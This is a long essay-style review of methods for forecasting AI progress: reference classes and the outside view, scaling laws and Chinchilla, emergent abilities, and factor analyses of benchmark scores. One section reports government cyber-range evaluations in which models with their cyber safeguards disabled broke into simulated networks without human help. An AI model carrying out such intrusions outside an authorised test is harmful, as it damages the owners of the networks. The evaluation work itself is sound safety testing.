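### When data can settle the choice

Two forecasters who prefer different classes can sometimes use data to settle the disagreement. In a procedure from Roth and colleagues, they collect the cases on which their models disagree substantially, then extract from these a large class on which the models' average predictions also differ. Say one model predicts that 70% of the cases in this class will turn out positive and the other predicts 50%. If 52% do, the first model is clearly wrong about this class, and lowering its predictions there by 18 points reduces its squared error. The forecasters repeat this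 until their models agree on nearly all cases. Each correction makes a model more accurate, so the process can't go on for long.

The procedure guarantees agreement, but not truth. It also requires a sample from the same population as the cases in question, and next year's AI models are not a random draw from past ones. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools ease the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Filling in the missing scores of today's models on today's benchmarks involves thousands of predictions, but the year in which AI can do most human work is a single case, and how to forecast it has been much harder to settle.

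### Which past transitions AI resembles

Much of that argument has been about the "outside view". EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains that a forecaster who takes the inside view of a project works from its details, while one who takes the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out. There is good evidence for the outside view in everyday planning. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, which would have been a more accurate forecast than the one based on their plans.

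The economist Robin Hanson's reference class for the arrival of advanced AI is the rare occasions when growth on Earth became much faster. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy at first doubled every 58 years and now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated from this series that the next mode of growth would double the economy every one to two weeks.

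Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligent AI, would put self-improving AI in a different class, with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside natural evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Another participant in the debate chose the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled their class and not the others.

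The two had argued about the underlying question five years earlier. Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from one distribution, and that someone who builds a reference class with an answer already in mind will pick cases that favour it. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict standard. He argued that people's detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition although the world isn't linear.

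Hanson's reply is persuasive for projects like essays, where there are plenty of past cases and people are known to be too optimistic, but it is much weaker for growth modes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that the planning experiments justify correcting a known bias, not trusting extrapolated trends in general. There are also only three jumps between Hanson's four modes, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to the economy. In the earlier example, five independent cases were too few even though a single index measured them all. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* adds that history contains many more such shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life, so even the list of cases is open to dispute.

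Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions, but causal reasoning also requires choosing categories. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, Hanson pointed out that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions that leave out detail and have a track record people can examine. That seems right, and forecasters should examine "general capability" in the same way.

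Hanson's choices also show how much a forecast depends on the reference class. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, records his view that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones and that AI was probably at least a century away. This forecast doesn't contradict his other one, because the class of past booms gives a date and the class of growth modes gives a speed, but only the first would have given people a reason to relax. That forecast looks poor now that models solve research-level physics questions, which models in earlier booms were far from being able to do.

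### Kokotajlo's case against the phrase

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should stop saying "outside view". He lists what people had come to mean by it: using reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the "inside view".

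The vagueness matters because it makes other methods seem supported by the evidence for reference classes, which didn't test them. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset of similar events or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo doesn't object to most of these methods and only asks people to name the one they are using. An analogy, for example, relies on fewer cases and looser similarities than a reference class, so people should call it an analogy.

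A reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes to drop those words. Another commenter thought the two lists reflected a real distinction between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo answered that there is no good evidence that whatever unites each list makes its methods reliable. The reviewer's milder advice, to ask people what they mean by the term, would probably solve most of the problem. But Kokotajlo's main point applies to capability indices too. Extending the ECI's trend is a different method from the one that worked for the students' essays, so it needs its own evidence.

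### Whether "impressiveness" can have a trend

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky raised a more basic concern, that AI doesn't develop in the order that people do. Computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Forecasters could put a date on Nobel-worthy research by AI if it first passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on, at a steady pace over decades.

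Karnofsky considered other orders in which AI might gain abilities. It might match the hardest mental tasks of insects, then of mice, then of monkeys, in which case it might not match a fourth-grader until the very end. Or it might manage whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. AI researchers Karnofsky knew disagreed about whether the same result was huge or trivial. Karnofsky concluded that experts would fiercely debate any definition of the vertical axis on a chart of "AI impressiveness".

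Surveying experts doesn't avoid this problem, because their answers depend on how the question describes the event. In a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2017), the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. A subset of respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was about 2138, although the two events should happen close together.

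Karnofsky instead proposes extrapolating underlying factors such as the size and cost of AI models. Similarly, someone who sees water heating towards 212°F can predict that it will boil, even though it shows no sign of bubbling at 150°F.

Forecasters can now answer that an axis for capability exists. METR's time horizon is close to one of the orderings that Karnofsky thought might confuse people, and the ECI derives its scale from test scores without relying on anyone's judgment of what is impressive. Such a number can predict something even if experts disagree about what capability is. This is a good answer to the complaint about the axis, but it doesn't show where on the axis transformative AI would arrive. We know that water boils at 212°F because people have boiled it many times. Nobody has seen transformative AI arrive, so no reference class shows what time horizon, index score or amount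 of computing power would be enough for it. The threshold is also unknown for Karnofsky's underlying factors.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that forecasters expect too little of AI when they extrapolate from its present abilities. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Deep learning, in which networks learn from data, soon proved that assumption wrong. Economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do, but didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

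The same habit affects economic forecasts. Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil retraces the calculation, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation is worthwhile for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Cutting costs on these by 15% raises their productivity by about 17.6% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176), so the overall gain is 4.6% × 17.6%, or roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but not for a decade in which AI learns to do entirely new tasks.

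For those tasks Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a system with its resources can do them. Developers already have enough computing power to match a brain and a human lifetime of learning, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one could take between 10³⁰ operations, perhaps the total developers have used so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on the computation evolution used, with each factor of ten equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers can trade one use of computing power against another.

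This method is weak because its answer depends heavily on assumptions that can't be checked against past cases. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁶ would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, part of an AI safety textbook, describes the brain as a reference class for such estimates, but that class has only one member. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead count the core abilities that AI has gained over the past ten to fifteen years and ask how many remain. This is also an extrapolation, and it requires deciding what counts as one ability.

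Erdil's historical examples are also mostly errors of description. Frey and Osborne assumed that a feature of the software of their time was permanent, rather than extending a measured trend too far. Adding harder tests to an index makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. When all models score zero on a test, there is no trend to extend, and Erdil notes that a straight line through very low scores could put success centuries away just before progress takes off. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. An index trend is therefore most useful over the next few years and on tasks where models already score above zero.

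## Scaling experiments: training loss and single tasks

Karnofsky proposed extrapolating the size and cost of AI models. Since 2020, researchers have also studied scale experimentally, by training series of language models that differ mainly in scale and measuring how performance changes along each series. These experiments let researchers control what varies, whereas a chart of released models can't separate the effects of size, data and training method, because companies change all of them at once. Scaling experiments are best at predicting training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

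### What training loss is

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, a model processes a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, and zero for a probability of 1. Training loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). Researchers call this number the perplexity.

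As a model grows, its loss usually follows a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

C is the quantity researchers increase, which can be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the number of training tokens, or compute (the total arithmetic that training takes). L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, because nobody could predict every next word. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and α sets how fast the curve falls. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental settings can give different slopes.

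### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and ten times as much compute, allocated optimally, multiplied it by about 0.89. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. The improvement carried over to kinds of text the models had not trained on, such as books and Wikipedia, where loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on the training text.

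Kaplan's results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. So developers built larger and larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of one training schedule for all runs, which made shorter runs look worse than they could have been.

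Their formula separates the two causes of excess loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by limited training on limited data. To test the balance of parameters and data implied by the formula, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

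The advice was right, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, and the margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

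L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

In this formula, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13, while each adds about 0.08 for Chinchilla. The predicted losses are about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%, but their MMLU scores differed by over seven points.

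### How well the laws hold in 2026

The Chinchilla formula is still widely used, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found a systematic error in it. The formula adds separate penalties for model size and data, but increasing both together lowers the loss by more than separate terms predict. *Skaling* raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k before adding the floor, and setting k = 1 gives the original formula.

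On two sets of training runs, they compared how well each formula predicted runs that they had left out of the fit:

| Average error in predicted loss | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range, first set | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Within the fitted range, second set | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Larger models and more data, first set | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Larger models and more data, second set | 5.2% | 0.7% |

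These predictions are good by the standards of most forecasting. However, an error of 2.5% on a loss of 2 is 0.05, nearly twice the predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A forecast with that error can be too coarse to distinguish two models that differ noticeably on an exam.

The two formulas also illustrate Goodman's problem with real measurements. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly, but at the scale of the largest training runs, the optimal number of tokens per parameter they predict differs a hundredfold. The new formula follows the measured trend in this ratio more closely.

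In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in small models. The main reason was poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the network adjusts. When the team tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate, even for models of 4 million parameters.

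Their laws extrapolated well to models about ten times as large. Beyond that size, the forecast depended mostly on the floor, and separate samples of runs gave very different floors. In one comparison of two network designs, the team had to decide whether the designs shared a floor. The design that was ahead in the experiments stayed ahead if they did, but if each had its own floor, the other design eventually overtook it at sizes nobody had tested.

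### Why loss extrapolates at all

Training loss falls smoothly partly because it is an average. Kaplan's main test set held 660 million tokens, and predicting each one draws on some small piece of knowledge or skill. A model might learn the capital of Mongolia suddenly, but thousands of such jumps at different scales add up to a smooth curve. Likewise, a capability index can rise smoothly whether scores on the individual tests improve smoothly or jump suddenly at different times.

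Averaging explains why the loss falls smoothly but not why it follows a power law. The mainstream explanation, as *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes it, is that the skills needed to predict text have power-law frequencies and models learn the common ones first. Liu and Gore argue instead that the exponents come from general features of today's networks and barely depend on the data. On their account, the part of the loss above the floor falls as the inverse sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

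The dispute matters for projection. If the exponent comes from the data, a developer who changes the data may also change the exponent. If Liu and Gore are right, new data would shift the curve without changing its exponent, and forecasters could trust the exponent across many more models. They cite as support Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 and the corrected value of 0.37, both close to their predicted one third. This is a loose test because the two figures come from largely the same runs, and Liu and Gore say that their hypothesis needs further verification.

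### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Most people outside a laboratory want to know whether a model can translate a contract or find a bug, not what its loss is. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues, describes a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. Ganguli and colleagues thought that predictable loss encouraged developers to build large models quickly, because the overall return was dependable, while unpredictable abilities made the consequences of releasing them hard to foresee.

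In the same year, Wei and colleagues called these surprises emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once size or compute passes some threshold. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model completes each with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the chance of full success is p¹⁰:

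| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the rate of full success from 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each step would show an improvement of only 15 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right tokens, the sharp jumps in their examples became gradual curves.

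This explains many jumps well, but it makes forecasting them only somewhat easier. At 50% per step, a model would fail every task in a 100-task test about nine times in ten, so the forecaster has to score the steps to see any progress. The forecast of p must also be precise, because someone who predicts 90% when the truth is 95% will expect 35% of tasks to succeed and see 60%. For a user who needs the whole task done, the jump is real whatever causes it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should still count as emergent when a finer measure shows steady growth.

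Scoring also doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models saved at various points in training on MMLU and another multiple-choice exam, C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two are continuous, yet all three measures improved sharply only after the training loss fell below a certain value. Multiple-choice questions also don't involve a chain of ten scored steps.

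Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, because a small model with long training can have the same loss as a large one with short training. But forecasters can't use the definition to locate the threshold for an untested ability until somebody has trained a model past it.

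### How often laws for single tasks hold

A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong option 0.15, and a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the score drops from one to zero because the larger model favors a wrong option. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to multiple-choice scores in 2024, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites that work among the evidence that scaling laws are much noisier for tasks than for loss.

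In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho checked scaling laws for downstream tasks, the ones people use a model for after pre-training. They found that as few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably. On other tasks, researchers have seen sudden jumps, scores that fall as models grow, and scores that fall and then recover.

That figure seems to depend on which tasks researchers choose and how much they hold constant. *Prescriptive Scaling* also cites controlled experiments in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute.

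*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that averages over many tasks follow smooth curves, as loss does, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. According to the paper, single tasks are hard to predict partly because loss is also an average, so it doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. The paper's method trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, this predicted accuracy 44% better than standard curves based on average loss. The detail lost in the average therefore helps to predict single tasks, much as Reynolds's examples would suggest.

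The link between training loss and task performance is strongest when the training data stay the same, and changing the data breaks it. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or design. When the team plotted scores on several easy tests against loss, the scores for both of their network designs fell on one curve.

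Even with fixed data, loss may not fully predict task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. The title of Liu's paper attributes this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

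Post-training weakens the link further. After pre-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This can change task scores a great deal without changing pre-training compute, so two products built on the same pre-trained model can have very different abilities.

### A jump between two generations

Progress on a single task can still be abrupt, as a recent case in cybersecurity shows. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

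In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, while the two newer models had succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

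The models had their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may have inflated its success rate. The comparison also wasn't a scaling experiment, since the model generations may differ in data and training as well as size.

Tests with more gradual scoring show smaller improvements. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on its own tests. Average success on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On tasks involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any task at the top level. A forecaster with these averages would have known that the new model was much better, but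 not that it would go from never succeeding on Zero Energy to always succeeding.

All-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the contrast, but the underlying change was probably still large. In a chain of ten independent steps, a model that completes each step 75% of the time has about an even chance of failing the whole chain twelve times in a row. To have an even chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, it needs to complete each step more than 99% of the time. Real attacks don't divide into ten independent steps, and the older model may have lacked one skill that every route required. In that case, even a smooth average over steps would have given little warning.

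### Which forecasts loss is good for

Loss is a better category than general capability for a developer planning a large training run. The developer can train small models on the same data, tune them carefully, and predict the loss of a model about ten times as large, often to within a few percent. Loss also helps the developer choose between two designs, because with the data fixed, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute. For these uses, loss meets most of the requirements for projection: a measured regularity, successful held-out predictions, and at least two candidate explanations of why the regularity holds.

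Training loss is much less useful for comparing models from different companies. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, and companies train on different data, so models with equal losses may differ in ability. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains in post-training. A capability index includes those gains and covers models from any company, so it is more relevant to most public forecasts, even though nobody has tested its trend under the controlled conditions that make loss predictable.

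Scaling laws relate training loss to compute rather than to time, so a forecast for 2028 also needs a forecast of how much compute developers will buy and how efficiently they will use it. To forecast a specific ability, the forecaster must also know how loss relates to success on that task, and past estimates of that relation have often failed. For such a forecast, scores on the task's separate steps are likely to be more informative than loss or a general capability index, provided that someone has identified the steps and models can already do some of them.

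## Correlation studies: one general factor across benchmarks

A capability index is a good guide to tests a model hasn't taken only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists found this pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and call it the positive manifold: scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Since 2023, researchers have looked for it in language models, and nearly all the correlations they report are positive. The researchers disagree about whether a single ability produces the pattern and, if not, how many do.

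### From correlations to a general factor

Suppose researchers give many models three tests, in law, mathematics and coding, and the scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.8. They rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3. They then find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. Here the three tests get equal weights and the eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only a third.

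For k tests that all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

When the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share the first component can have.

Factor analysis is similar to this method, but it first sets aside the variation unique to each test, such as the effect of an odd question format, and explains only the variation the tests share. In the example, a single general factor would account for 80% of the variance, slightly less than the component's 87%, because the component also includes some of the unique variation.

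The same 87% can come from tests that have no skill in common. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts, one that rises with the model's release date and one that is unique to the test. If the date part has four times the variance of the unique part, the correlation between any two tests is 4/(4 + 1), which is again 0.8. But among models released on the same day, the correlation is zero, and a model's law score doesn't help predict its coding score. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among primary school children because both increase with age.

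### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), and concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic". Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse.

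This was the first study of its kind, and its sample was too small to support firm conclusions. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as the team expected with so few models. Two versions of InstructGPT davinci scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor and account for more than three quarters of the variation in reasoning scores. No other model scored above 1.1. One small model, InstructGPT ada, accounts for more than half of the variation in language modelling scores. The factors may be real, but they mostly reflect what was unusual about a few models from one company.

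Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed models with very similar scores or names, because many were near copies of one another, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

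Some of that difference comes from measurement quality. Random error lowers correlations, and models' tests have less of it because models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of 0.97 for the models' tests, on a scale where 1 means no random error, and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a human intelligence test. The standard correction, which here amounts to dividing the correlation by the reliability, gives about 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people, closing nearly half of the gap.

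The tests were also similar to one another. Nine of the 12 consist of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and none measures spatial ability. Three composites, covering ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill gained from training.

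Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on about 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A methods note on the same page gives these two figures the other way round.) Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if mathematics tests correlated no better with one another than with history tests, there would be no evidence for a distinct mathematical ability. Epoch AI's two medians differ by only 0.11, which is weak evidence for such an ability.

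In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the largest share among studies with large samples. They then adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients, including a card-sorting game with a hidden rule that changes without warning, and gave them to ten models. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. This correlation is good evidence for a general factor because the adapted tests look nothing like an exam.

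The exception in the new battery was a set of picture puzzles in which the model chooses the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on these had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it would take many more models to find out whether the puzzles lie outside the general factor.

### Why one study finds one factor and another finds eight

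An analysis of ten tests produces ten components, and researchers have to decide how many to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component accounts for more variance than a single test contributes. In parallel analysis, which is stricter, researchers generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is clearly larger than that of the corresponding component in the random data. The Hull method selects the number of factors that best balances fit against simplicity.

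Rules for deciding how many components to keep can disagree about the same scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed nine models on six benchmarks and found a second component with an eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep this component, but parallel analysis rejects it because random scores produced a second component at least that large about 65% of the time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept | Largest factor's share |
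|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total variance |

The percentages in the last column are not all comparable. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that the five factors together explain, so it would be smaller as a share of total variance.

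Sample size also affects how many factors a study finds. With thousands of models, random data produce components with eigenvalues barely above 1, so even a weak regularity can pass parallel analysis. This is probably one reason Kearns kept five factors and Haznitrama and colleagues kept one. Two methods can also disagree on the same sample. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the scores badly. They had expected four smaller factors below the general one, as in a standard theory of human abilities, but that model failed altogether. They accepted a model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

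In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, the highest count among these studies. They used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, which favours keeping more of them. The eight factors were quite stable. Leaving out a random 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. But some were weak. The factor for social and ethical judgment explains only about 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it (a loading of 0.38). Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

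After choosing how many factors to use, researchers usually rotate them so that each lines up with a cluster of tests. Rotation divides the shared variation differently among the factors without changing how much they explain together. Burnell and colleagues' 33% was calculated after rotation. Before rotation, the first component explained at least 58% of the variance, given the average correlation of 0.56 among the 27 tests. The same calculation for Ilić and Gignac's tests gives at least 75%.

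The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Each is compatible with a large general component and several smaller groupings, and whether to report one factor or eight depends partly on the purpose. Using eight skills didn't help predict which models people prefer overall. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the votes, while a plain average of task scores reached about 0.86. One question-answering task reached 0.97 on its own, but that figure is inflated because the task was picked as the best of 44 after seeing the results.

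### How much is due to date and size

Differences in release date inflate some of these correlations. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores from a wide range of dates tend to correlate. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank two models that far apart in the same order. One of the other benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

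Krakauer measured the effect of time for 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. Dates alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Removing their effect lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others. A straight line can't remove every effect of time, since progress may speed up or slow down, but Ilić and Gignac's sample supports the same conclusion. Half of their models had submission dates within about three months of one another, and the general factor was still large.

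Model size is a more serious alternative explanation for the correlations. Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve relating scores to the number of parameters, then correlated the remaining differences in scores across tasks. Controlling for size this way lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3, or from roughly 62% to 49% of the variance.

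Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size and is illusory once size is included in the model. In a standard analysis of the raw scores, one factor dominated, with the 72% shown in the table. Kearns then built a model that accounts for size and converts the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and the 100% limit. In this model no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

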